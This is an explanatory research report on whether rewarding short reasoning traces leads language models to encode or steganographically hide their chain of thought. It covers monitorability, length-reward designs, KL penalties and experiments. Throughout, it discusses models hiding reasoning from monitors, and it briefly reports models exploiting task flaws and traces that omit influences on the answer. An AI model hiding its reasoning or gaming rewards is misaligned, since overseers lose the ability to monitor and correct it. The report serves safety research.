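# Does rewarding short reasoning traces lead language models to encode their reasoning?

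## What is encoded reasoning, and why does it matter for reading a model's trace?

Encoded reasoning is step-by-step computation that a language model carries out in text that people cannot read. It matters most for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. Developers and safety researchers read those steps to find out how a model reached its answer and whether it planned anything it should not do. Developers also train models to write fewer steps, because each one takes time and money. Some researchers worry that this training pushes models to write their steps in a code that people cannot read.

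### Tokens, traces and training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. A sampling step then picks one and adds it to the sequence for the next pass. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text the model produces this way before its final answer.

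Models first learn to predict text that humans wrote, so their traces start out in ordinary language. During reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to a problem, each with its own trace, and an automatic checker scores each sample. Training then makes the tokens in higher-scoring samples more likely, which changes the traces. In purely outcome-based training, the score depends on the final answer alone, so the wording of the trace shifts only because some ways of writing lead to correct answers more often than others.

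A length reward is any training signal that favours samples with fewer tokens, whether a penalty, a target or a hard budget. If two samples reach the right answer, one in 900 tokens and one in 450, the shorter one gets a higher reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce samples like it. Compression is the resulting shortening, here to 50% of the original length. The token count is the same whether the missing tokens were pleasantries or the steps that decided the answer.

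### Why the written steps can matter to the answer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers. A later token can draw on what the layers computed at earlier tokens, but information can get from a high layer back to a low one only through a token that the model writes and then receives as input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory.

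Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a number. They break a network's computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers each. They then look for the longest chain in which every operation needs the result of the one before, and they cut the chain wherever it meets something a person can read, such as a written token. Operations that can run side by side add nothing to the chain. Adding up eight numbers takes three levels rather than seven, because pairs can be summed at the same time, and in general *n* numbers take log₂ *n* levels. For a transformer with *L* layers, internal vectors of *D* numbers and a text of *T* tokens, the depth of one pass grows in proportion to

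*L* · (log *T* + log *D*).

Extra layers therefore add much more depth than longer texts, which add very little. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest. Much of that depth comes from summing long lists of numbers inside matrix multiplications, so these figures are far from being counts of reasoning steps in the everyday sense.

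Complexity theory also supports this. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* intermediate steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with *T* gates can solve, while the same transformer without a trace can solve only a much narrower class. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a trace adds little power when the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and more when it grows in proportion to that length. These results describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't set a minimum trace length for a particular model on a particular task. They also concern the number of tokens, not their meaning, so they would hold even if no person could interpret the tokens.

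Trace text is load-bearing when the model needs it to reach its answer, so that changing the text changes the answer. Even a long trace may not be load-bearing. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes load-bearing traces from internalised reasoning. In internalised reasoning, the model uses the extra forward passes it gets while writing the trace but doesn't need the particular words it writes. The paper calls a trace vacuous if it does not help the model at all.

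How long this argument will hold depends on architecture. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) applied a refined version of the measure to models with public weights. They found slow growth over recent years, with no model that reasons in text above about 17,000. Designs that feed internal vectors back into the network in place of words could multiply that figure by the number of such steps, and such a model might need to write very little. By design, the measure also doesn't account for ordinary training, so it stays the same under "aggressive length penalties" even if they make the trace illegible. Low serial depth is thus a reason to expect that a hard task will leave something in the trace, but not that people will be able to read it, and length rewards may affect whether they can.

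### Why people read traces, and why developers shorten them

Korbak and colleagues set out the standard case for monitoring, where a person or model reads traces to detect unwanted reasoning or influences. They give two reasons to expect a monitor to find such signs. The first, necessity, is that severe harms such as a sophisticated cyberattack probably take long planning, which a model has to do in its trace. The second, propensity, is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without doing so. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tasks have written phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

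A model's propensity to reason in its trace is the weaker ground for relying on that trace. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty, among other things, might weaken this propensity by causing the model to skip important steps. They also concede that a trace could contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating reasoning happens elsewhere, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

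Monitorability is the usual name for how well a monitor can infer a given property of a model's behaviour from the trace. It differs from faithfulness, which is how well a trace reflects what determined the answer, and which studies measure in ways that disagree. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave models hints about test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later applied other measures of faithfulness. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test were faithful by these measures.

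Evidence on how well monitoring works is mixed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Exame reports the opposite result from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had one OpenAI model check records of another model's misbehaviour in a simulation. The checker missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's documentation neither gives the number of records nor explains the difference, so it is hard to know how far the result generalises.

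Recent evidence from frontier models is less encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. By September, its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra often writes "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". Sheffield and colleagues think a deeper architecture may have contributed, while OpenAI said it was confident that architectural changes were not the cause. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of length rewards, but it would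 be worth testing whether they produce short traces with missing evidence.

Developers have reason to shorten traces anyway, because every token takes another forward pass, which uses computing power and keeps the user waiting. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, summarised earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long trace sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build such systems, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could stop traces from revealing models' reasoning.

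### One coin, five traces

A small puzzle shows what shortening a trace might do to it. A coin starts heads up, and the model receives five instructions: flip, keep, flip, flip, keep. After each instruction in turn, the coin shows tails, tails, heads, tails and tails, so the answer is tails. The table gives five traces that could precede that answer.

| Kind of trace | What the model might write | What a reader learns |
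| --- | --- | --- |
| Full trace | "It starts heads. Flip makes it tails. Keep leaves it tails. Flip makes it heads. Flip makes it tails. Keep leaves it tails." | Every state |
| Legible shorthand | "H. F→T, K→T, F→H, F→T, K→T." | Every state, after a moment's thought |
| Omission | "Heads after the third instruction, so tails at the end." | Two of the five states |
| Encoded reasoning | "mor: vel, vel, mor, vel, vel" | That something odd is going on |
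| Steganographic reasoning | "Take the hill path on Monday and Tuesday, the lake path on Wednesday, and the hill path on Thursday and Friday." | A plan for a week of walks |

Developers who reward short traces hope to get legible shorthand, which is much shorter than the full trace but gives a monitor the same information. With omission, the trace remains readable but leaves out a step or an influence on the answer. The model may have done the missing work inside the network or not done it at all.

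In encoded reasoning, all the steps are present but in a form that people cannot read, and nothing disguises this. It can be hard to distinguish from shorthand. In one experiment by Skaf and colleagues, a model learned to write "R" and "L" in place of "Heads" and "Tails". A person who could see the puzzle would probably work out the code quickly, but a program that searches for the forbidden words would miss it.

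Steganographic reasoning is computation carried out through text that appears to be about something else. It is easy to confuse with steganographic messaging, which hides a value the model already has. If a user gives the model the finished list of coin states and asks it to hide them in advice about walks, the output could match the plan in the table word for word, but it would be messaging because the model had nothing left to work out. To reason through the plan, the model has to recover "tails" from Monday's hill path, apply the next instruction, choose a path for Tuesday that encodes the result, and keep the advice sensible. We can tell the two apart only by intervening on the text. If changing Wednesday's lake to a hill also changes the final answer, the model was using the plan to compute it.

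The plan also illustrates two terms from the study of hidden messages. Capacity is the number of bits of hidden information that a receiver can recover from a text, which is at most five for the plan's five heads-or-tails states. A paraphrasing defence has a trusted model reword a trace to remove information hidden in its wording while keeping its meaning. This defence would work poorly here because the hills and lakes are part of the advice's meaning, so any faithful rewording would keep them.

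The coin task is a flawed test of reasoning, though, because a model can ignore the intermediate states and check whether the number of flips is odd. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that a transformer can compute this in parallel without writing anything down, so a correct answer does not show that the model used its trace. Their harder test is a shell game with a ball under one of five cups. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, a transformer can follow that game internally for only a limited number of moves before it has to write the state down.

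Papers use different terms for encoded reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, use "encoded reasoning" for steps that a model hides by steganography. Skaf and colleagues call a chain of thought steganographic when the model relies on it to reach its answer and a given monitor fails to detect its content. The "R" and "L" trace meets that definition because their monitor searched for forbidden strings. Schulz and colleagues reserve "steganographic" for text that looks innocent and use "encoded reasoning" when the encoding is not concealed. This report follows their usage, because a length reward gives a model an evident reason to write less but none to make its text look innocent.

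These outcomes also need different measurements. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores traces on legibility and coverage. Omission should lower coverage but not affect legibility, while encoding should lower legibility. A steganographic trace could score well on legibility and still completely mislead its reader.

An experiment could answer this question by training two copies of a model, one with a reward for short traces and one without, with no penalty on particular words and no monitor to evade. The comparison could show whether the first copy's trace loses steps, becomes text that people cannot follow, or starts to carry its computation in text that appears to be about another subject. If the wording does become strange, a further test could show whether changing it changes the answer.

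## Why might rewarding short traces push a model towards a private code?

When training rewards only outcomes, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model spends 50 tokens on it or 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes. Developers have added incentives for brevity in several ways. The baselines in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) include hard limits, soft penalties that grow once a response passes a threshold, and rewards that depend on a response's length relative to others for the same problem. These designs affect different responses, and only some keep favouring shorter ones after the padding is gone.

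### Four length rewards

In the formulas below, *R* is the reward for one response, *n* is the response's length in tokens, and *c* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, used the simplest design, a hard budget. They cut every response off after *L* tokens and score what is left:

*R* = 1 if the first *L* tokens contain a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise.

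A response that runs over the token budget is cut off before its answer and gets no reward. Within the budget, length doesn't directly affect the reward. If the budget is 4,000 tokens, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the response takes 400 tokens or 3,900. A model that usually needs 3,900 tokens will sometimes run over, so it benefits from leaving a margin, but that benefit fades as its responses get shorter. Hou and colleagues lowered the budget in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000. The average response from one small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574 on four maths tests, while its average accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%.

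Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead wrote a target length *t* into each prompt and penalised the model for missing it:

*R* = *c* − α · |*t* − *n*|

They set α to 0.0003 and drew the targets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens, so a response that misses its target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 in reward. The penalty applies to both right and wrong answers, whether they are too short or too long. A low target strongly favours short responses. If the prompt asks for 100 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns −0.17, which is less than the 0 for a wrong answer of exactly 100 tokens. With a high target, the model can instead gain reward by padding an easy answer.

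Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a variant that treats the target as a maximum:

*R* = *c* · clip(α · (*t* − *n*) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Here "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, shorter correct answers earn more, and wrong answers earn nothing at any length. Developers have used both versions to train larger models. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training that model on the exact-length reward for about 300 steps and then on the maximum-length reward for about 100.

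Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, set no fixed length at all. They compare each response with the others that the model sampled for the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (*n* − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

*R* = 1 + *w* · λ for a right answer, and *R* = *w* · min(0, λ) for a wrong one.

The shortest response in the group has a λ of 0.5 and the longest has −0.5. The weight *w* sets how much length counts relative to correctness. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short, so the model isn't rewarded for giving up quickly.

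Suppose the model samples four responses to a problem. One has 100 tokens and is wrong, and the others have 200, 300 and 500 tokens and are correct. The lengths span 400 tokens, so the 200-token response lies a quarter of the way up the range and has a λ of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The 300-token response has a λ of 0, and the 500-token response has −0.5. With a weight of 1, the four rewards are 0, 1.25, 1.0 and 0.5.

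Training then compares each reward with the group's mean, which is 0.69. It makes responses above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. The 500-token response falls below the mean, so training discourages it even though its answer is right. Without the length reward, the three correct responses would each have earned 1 against a mean of 0.75, and training would have encouraged all of them. In this group, training starts to discourage the longest response once the weight on the length reward passes about 0.57.

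Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise length only in correct answers:

*R* = *c* · (1 − α · σ((*n* − *m*) / *s*))

The mean *m* and standard deviation *s* describe the lengths of the correct responses to that prompt. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so even an extremely long response can't lose more than α. Length is measured separately for each prompt, so hard problems, which need long traces, aren't penalized more than easy ones. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe this penalty in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* as pushing every response to be shorter, but under the formula a wrong answer earns 0 at any length.

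The table applies all four rewards to the same group of responses.

| Response | Hard budget of 400 tokens | Target of 300 tokens, α = 0.0003 | Group-relative reward, weight 1 | Correct-only penalty, α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens, wrong | 0 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 tokens, right | 1 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.87 |
| 300 tokens, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 500 tokens, right | 0 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
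| Group mean | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Arora and Zanette keep α below 1 so that a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, but training still discourages a correct answer that scores below the group's mean. In this group, the correct 500-token response scores just above the mean when α is 0.5, and would fall below it if α exceeded about 0.59. When every response to a problem is correct, any positive α puts the longest ones below the mean. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a method called DRPO that avoids this by weighting correct responses by length but comparing the weights only with each other, so every correct response gets some encouragement.

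When a model solves a problem on every attempt, the correctness rewards are all equal, so under Kimi k1.5's reward or Arora and Zanette's penalty, only length separates the responses. Some response in the group is always longer than the others, so the pressure to shorten continues however short they have all become. A hard budget, by contrast, gives no signal on such a problem once every response fits within it. If length rewards do produce private codes, the codes should appear first under group-relative rewards and very low targets, where a model still gains from a shorter trace after it has dropped everything unnecessary.

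### From saving tokens to a code

The idea that a model might hide information in its own reasoning predates rewards for short traces. Alex Ray (2022), in *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, argued that this could happen in any system that receives its own text back as input, for two reasons. First, language offers many ways to express the same content, through choices of synonym, word order, punctuation and spelling, a freedom Ray called the "null space" of natural language. Second, training applies optimisation pressure, reinforcing whatever goes along with success.

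Ray imagined a loop in which a model writes traces, an external measure scores them, and the successful ones go back into the training data. Small choices of wording are random at first, but some happen to correlate with information that helps later steps, and traces with those choices succeed a little more often. Training on these traces strengthens the link until the wording carries the information reliably. Ray stressed that the model doesn't need to intend to deceive or understand what a reader can see. The loop doesn't need elaborate reinforcement learning either, since adding sampled text to the training set is enough.

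Ray's example concerned accuracy, not length. The system receives a useful clue at the first step and loses access to it later, so passing the clue along improves its accuracy. This is steganographic messaging, not steganographic reasoning.

Roger and Greenblatt wrote that training may reward right answers while penalising some intermediate steps, either because the steps make the text too long or because they don't match what the user expects. They credited this idea to Ray and to a 2023 comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. A model trained this way would get the most reward if it could benefit from the steps without writing them in the penalised form.

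A reward for short traces might, by itself, push a model towards a private code. Intermediate results help the model reach right answers, but each token lowers the reward, so the model gains if it can record the same results in fewer tokens. Ordinary prose uses many more tokens than the results need. For the score, only the model has to understand the shorter notation, because the same network writes the trace and reads it back, and training adjusts both abilities together. The score depends only on the final answer and the length, so a notation that people can follow earns no more than an equally short one that they can't.

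The last of these steps makes the code private. The sender and the receiver share the same weights, so any convention that works for the model is available to both, without the prior agreement two people would need. One commenter on Ray's post proposed training several models separately and making them respond to each other's thoughts, so that a shared convention could not easily form.

Roger and Greenblatt argued that a model could learn to reason in a private code even though human text contains almost no such reasoning, because reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that its human examples lack. They gave the example of AlphaGo, which learned to play Go better than the people whose games it had studied. They added that a working code might let a model reason, in principle, for as many serial steps as its number of layers multiplied by its number of tokens, and that nobody could follow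 those steps.

### How much room a text has

In principle, a private code could make traces much shorter. A model that picks each token from a vocabulary of 131,072 can convey at most log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits per token. The five states of the coin puzzle take five bits to record, so one token could hold all of them, while the full English trace uses 23 words.

Real text falls far below that ceiling, because most tokens are fairly predictable from those before them. Roger and Greenblatt measured how much choice remains in answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model. At each position they took the model's probabilities for the next token and computed the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Entropy is 0 when only one token is possible, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are. Added up over whole answers to general instructions, the entropy averaged 783 bits over 1,274 characters,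 or about 0.6 bits a character. For maths questions it averaged 521 bits over 807 characters, nearly the same rate.

If a token covers about four characters, as is common in English, 0.6 bits a character is about 2.5 bits a token, or roughly 15% of the 17-bit ceiling. A code can reach that ceiling only if it can use any token at any point, however odd the text looks. If the text has to look like the model's usual output, the code is limited to choices the model could have made anyway, which carry about 2.5 bits a token. Even that figure is generous, because those choices include which example to give and which argument to make first, and a code that used all of them would dictate what the text was about.

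Hiding information in ordinary-looking text therefore takes about seven times as many tokens as writing it in the densest possible undisguised code. A reward for short traces discourages this kind of hiding, because the ordinary words around a hidden message add to the trace's length like any others.

An open code also saves less when compared with legible shorthand instead of full sentences, and it has to be shorter than that shorthand to be worth learning. "Tails, tails, heads, tails, tails" records every state of the coin in five words, each common enough that a model can probably write it in one or two tokens. Replacing them with invented words such as "vel" and "mor" saves nothing. English and mathematical notation already have short forms for most of what a maths trace has to record, and a private code would save little in those cases.

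A code could save more tokens on ideas that take many words each time they come up. Another commenter on Ray's post set aside the case in which a model invents a new language to express such ideas in fewer tokens. A mathematician who needed the same long expression twenty times would define it as *x* once and write *x* from then on, which is shorter and which readers can still follow. The notation becomes private only if the definition is missing. A model that had used *x* for the same thing in thousands of training problems might no longer need the definition, and could save more tokens by leaving it out. This could make a trace unreadable without the model trying to hide anything.

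### Why disguise needs another pressure

The two reasons that Roger and Greenblatt gave for penalising intermediate steps would push a model towards different kinds of trace. If steps are penalised for their length, a short, strange-looking trace avoids the penalty. If they are penalised because a reader objects to their content, a strange-looking trace may attract the same objection, so the model does better with a harmless-looking cover story, which a length penalty alone would not reward.

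CycleGAN, a system that translates images of one kind into another and back again, is an early example of a model learning to hide information without being asked to. As Roger and Greenblatt recount, Chu and colleagues found in 2017 that it had learned to conceal details of the original inside the translated image, which helped it reconstruct the original more accurately. Some of this information was stored in a different part of the image from the part it described. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction, so the translated image had to keep these details, but it also required that image to look like a normal example of its kind, so the details couldn't be visible.

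CycleGAN shows that ordinary training can produce hidden codes, but its training signal was more detailed than the one language models usually get. Its networks passed images directly to each other during training, so the error in the final reconstruction could be used to calculate how the first network should adjust every pixel. A reasoning trace consists of sampled tokens, and the reward scores the whole trace without identifying which word to change or how.

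For language models, the pressure to look normal may come from a term that many developers add for other reasons. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning:

KL = Σ *p*(*y*) · log₂ (*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

The sum is over possible texts *y*, where *p* is the trained model's probability of *y* and *q* is the reference model's. Training subtracts a multiple of KL from the reward, which discourages the model from writing text that the reference model would almost never write.

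Ray argued that the KL term would push hidden information into the null space of language, where it wouldn't be penalised. A commenter correctly objected that KL would penalise it there too. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two phrases with the same meaning, and the trained model always picks the first. The KL divergence is then exactly one bit, because the trained model writes with certainty a phrase that had a probability of one half.

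Ray accepted that any change adds to KL, but made the narrower claim that hiding information adds least where the model was already undecided. The formula supports this. Choosing between two equally likely phrases adds one bit each time, while writing an odd token to which the reference model gives a chance of one in a million adds about 20 bits. A model under a strong KL term can therefore pass on one bit with a much smaller KL penalty by choosing between synonyms than by writing a nonsense word. Ray added that developers would struggle to notice, because KL rises anyway as a model gets better at its task, and the part due to hidden information wouldn't stand out.

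The commenter also doubted that useful information would naturally end up in a trace's wording. Language models learn grammar quickly and almost perfectly, but are slower to produce coherent ideas. Departures from normal grammar should therefore incur a large KL penalty, and changes to what the text is about a comparatively small one. On this view, training would mostly change the concepts in a trace, where people could read them. The commenter suggested comparing the trained model's predictions with the reference model's to see where they differ, and perhaps penalising changes to punctuation, filler words and synonyms more heavily. Ray replied that training for performance changes all the predictions to some degree, so the comparison would always show differences in both wording and concepts. He thought experiments would settle such questions better than argument.

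A KL penalty, which keeps a model close to a reference model, discourages openly coded reasoning. A reference model trained on human text gives low probability to strings of invented symbols, so a trace full of them would incur a large penalty at every token. Plain reasoning in short sentences would incur a much smaller one. With a length reward, a KL penalty and no penalty on content, the highest-scoring trace should be brief and readable. If a penalty on content is added, plain reasoning lowers the score too, and the KL term can then encourage the model to disguise its reasoning as innocent-looking text.

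How much protection a KL penalty gives depends on the reference model. Kimi Team and colleagues measure KL against the model from the previous round of training, not the original. Each round can therefore move the wording a little further from ordinary language, and the resulting model becomes the reference for the next round. This slows the drift but doesn't limit how far it can go.

### What stands between a model and a code

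Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour a model already shows occasionally, so the model must produce a code by chance before any reward can favour it. Roger and Greenblatt thought encoded reasoning might be very hard to learn for this reason, since it hardly ever appears in the text models learn from. In an ordinary training run, Hou and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 2,470 problems, or about 40,000 traces in one pass over the data. A way of writing that turns up once in a million traces would probably never appear in such a pass. Arora and Zanette obtained their shorter traces after only 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which leaves little time for such rare writing to turn up repeatedly.

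Even after a model finds an odd notation, it must write the right symbol for each value and later treat that symbol as meaning that value. If it does only the first, its answer is no better than if it had written random symbols, so it gets no extra reward. Even when Roger and Greenblatt gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 2,000 examples in which one of 18 opening sentences stood for an intermediate result, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately in two of six training runs.

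A code could also emerge gradually, which would weaken this objection considerably. A model might first drop articles, then verbs, then shorten words it uses often. Each change saves a few tokens, and the model can still understand the result because it differs only slightly from what it could read before. Training can therefore reward every stage, and the model would not have to find the final notation all at once. That notation might be hard for a person to follow. This explanation works much better for open shorthand than for steganographic reasoning, where every stage would have to carry useful information and also look like ordinary text about something else.

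Leaving things out is easier than either. Samples for the same problem already differ in how often the model hesitates, checks its work or restates the question, so training can favour shorter traces from the first step. Reasoning traces also contain a lot that can be removed. Hou and colleagues observe that ordinary models could answer many test questions in under 1,000 tokens where a reasoning model uses thousands. After their training, phrases expressing hesitation became much rarer, while those expressing core computation became slightly more common.

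A model can leave out even more of its reasoning when it doesn't need the trace. The commenter who set aside invented languages also asked why a model would gain more from hiding what it knows than from stating it. A model that knows the answer at the first step can give it and stop, and one that knows a useful fact can write it down. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as a model that has to take notes on a passage it won't see again, or a trace whose length is fixed in advance. A length reward adds to the commenter's doubt, because a model that already knows the answer earns the most by stopping at once.

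The amount of computation in one forward pass also limits how much a code can shorten a trace. To pack the five coin states into one token, the model has to compute all five before it writes that token. If it can do that in a single pass, it doesn't need the token to get the answer. Otherwise, it has to write down an earlier state first and continue from there. A code can shorten the record of each step, but it can't reduce the number of passes below what the computation requires. A model that reasons step by step usually reaches the limit on computation per token well before it reaches the 17-bit limit on storage.

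Reading and writing a dense code also uses some of that computation. In one pass, the model would have to decode the earlier symbols, work out the next step of the problem and encode the result. The more bits each symbol carries, the more of its layers the model is likely to use for translation. Roger and Greenblatt make a related point about schemes that people design to hide information. Those schemes can use hash functions, long intermediate texts that nobody else sees and a key shared in advance, while a model can use only what fits inside its own passes.

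These limits suggest that a code would be most useful in a narrow range, when the model has cut the padding from its reasoning but still has enough forward passes to solve the problem. QwQ-32B, one of the models Hou and colleagues trained, may have reached that range. Its average response on a hard maths test fell from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point further shortening made accuracy drop sharply. A model with a denser notation could have stayed accurate there. Hou and colleagues think better training settings and data might have helped QwQ-32B, and a longer run might have given it more chance to find such a notation.

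## Have length rewards produced unreadable reasoning so far?

The closest thing to a direct test is *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a research mentorship programme. The researchers wanted to study a model that reasoned in text people couldn't read and still got its answers right. They hoped small token budgets would produce one, but they had found no good example after several attempts.

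### Training under a token budget

The SPAR researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a fairly small open reasoning model, on Big-Math, a large set of maths problems. They used Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-length reward, usually with α set to 0.002, nearly seven times the original value. At that setting, every 100 tokens over the target lowered the reward by 0.2, so using them raised the expected reward only if they increased the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points.

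One run mixed problems with a 10-token budget and problems with a 500-token budget. After 8,000 training examples, the model had learned to write less when the prompt gave a smaller budget, but its responses under the 10-token budget still averaged about 270 tokens. They were correct 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% under the 500-token budget. Under the larger budget, the model sometimes made up a "second problem" to fill the space.

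That run gave the model a strong incentive to use a denser notation, but the run was short. At the usual α, the 270-token responses earned an average reward of about 0.35 (0.865 − 0.002 × 260), while the same accuracy in 100 tokens would have earned about 0.69.

A longer run used 30,000 examples and a budget of 50 tokens for every problem. By the end, the model had mostly stopped doing useful computation and was adjusting its responses to come out at exactly 50 tokens. The exact-length reward penalises even small misses, so over long runs the model kept getting closer to the target length while its accuracy fell. Sometimes even the training reward fell, so this run is weak evidence about what kind of 50-token trace would have scored best. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance, and attributes this to the way the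 two combine. The collapse may therefore have come from the reward's design rather than from a limit on how short useful reasoning can be.

The researchers then changed the reward to allow a margin *w* around the target:

*R* = *c* − α · max(0, |*t* − *n*| − *w*)

With *w* at 50, a response within 50 tokens of its target loses no reward. Training also lowered the budget gradually over 30,000 problems. The budget was drawn from between 300 and 500 tokens during the first quarter of training, and from between 0 and 200 during the last 15%. By the end, responses averaged about 180 tokens and varied little with the exact budget. Accuracy had dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. The model still seemed to do real calculations on some simple problems, and its reasoning was generally legible, though not always coherent.

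The shrinking-budget run is the most informative of the three because the model was missing many answers because it lacked space, so a denser notation would have helped. None appeared, and the model wrote less and got more problems wrong. The researchers found this somewhat reassuring, since many leading models are now trained with token budgets.

These results offer little reassurance about larger models or longer runs. To save computing power, the SPAR researchers trained a small set of added weights and froze the rest of the network. They typically sampled five responses per problem, or about 150,000 traces for 30,000 problems, which gives a rare notation little chance to appear. A larger model would also have more capacity in each forward pass to handle a dense code. The researchers thought that a larger model, a better reward or more tuning might produce compressed reasoning with a smaller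 loss of accuracy.

Traces can shrink even further without any length reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewarded models according to how probable they made a reference answer after writing a trace. On tasks whose answers a program can't check, the traces fell to about 10 tokens, including formatting, and never recovered. The models stopped writing out their reasoning instead of writing it more densely. The paper hypothesizes that the starting model had not learned to use traces, so early in training it predicted answers better after short ones. A penalty on very short traces kept them longer, but the models then did no better than models given ordinary supervised training.

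### What shortened traces look like

Less drastic length rewards mostly remove hesitation. Arora and Zanette's penalty cut a model's backtracking from 19.14 to 6.39 times per answer on a standard maths test, though the drop could reflect shorter answers having fewer places to backtrack. Early in 2026, two researchers applied the same penalty to two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, and found that the word "wait" also appeared less often per token. Among correct traces for the same problem, the longest contained "wait" at a higher rate than the shortest, so rewarding short traces also rewarded a lower rate of "wait". The researchers saw no degenerate text in any of their runs.

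Length rewards also remove some reasoning that affects the answer. The same researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens in which "independent" was misspelled once, and asked how many spelling errors it contained. Before training, the model recited the text word by word, checked each word, and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with a length penalty, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong answers, it had considered the text a paragraph at a time and concluded that there were no errors.

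Each percentage comes from about 100 attempts on a single text, so the 10-point difference is roughly 2.3 standard errors. This is decent evidence of a change on this task but weak evidence about tasks in general. The model chose the coarser method at the start of its trace, so the penalty had affected its plan as well as its phrasing. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it went back to checking every word. A monitor could easily read the shortened trace and see that the model had skipped the word-by-word check.

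A widely used model trained with a length penalty does write reasoning that is closer to code. *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, examines traces from DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers combined a length penalty with a reward for keeping to one language. The essay's author gave the model puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Its sentences were nearly complete early in a trace, but later it dropped verbs and the spaces after commas, abbreviated the animals' names, and occasionally inserted a Chinese word into the English.

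The abbreviations don't save tokens, although they look like the start of a private notation. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, "Fish" is one and "Fs" is two, and "Cat" and "Ct" are one each. A passage of the model's shorthand took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the words written out took 89. A length penalty can't directly reward an abbreviation that uses extra tokens. The author concludes that the model was imitating the hurried notes of people working through a problem, and cites its Chinese as evidence. Some characters made no sense in context but sounded the same as characters that would have made sense, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by its pronunciation.

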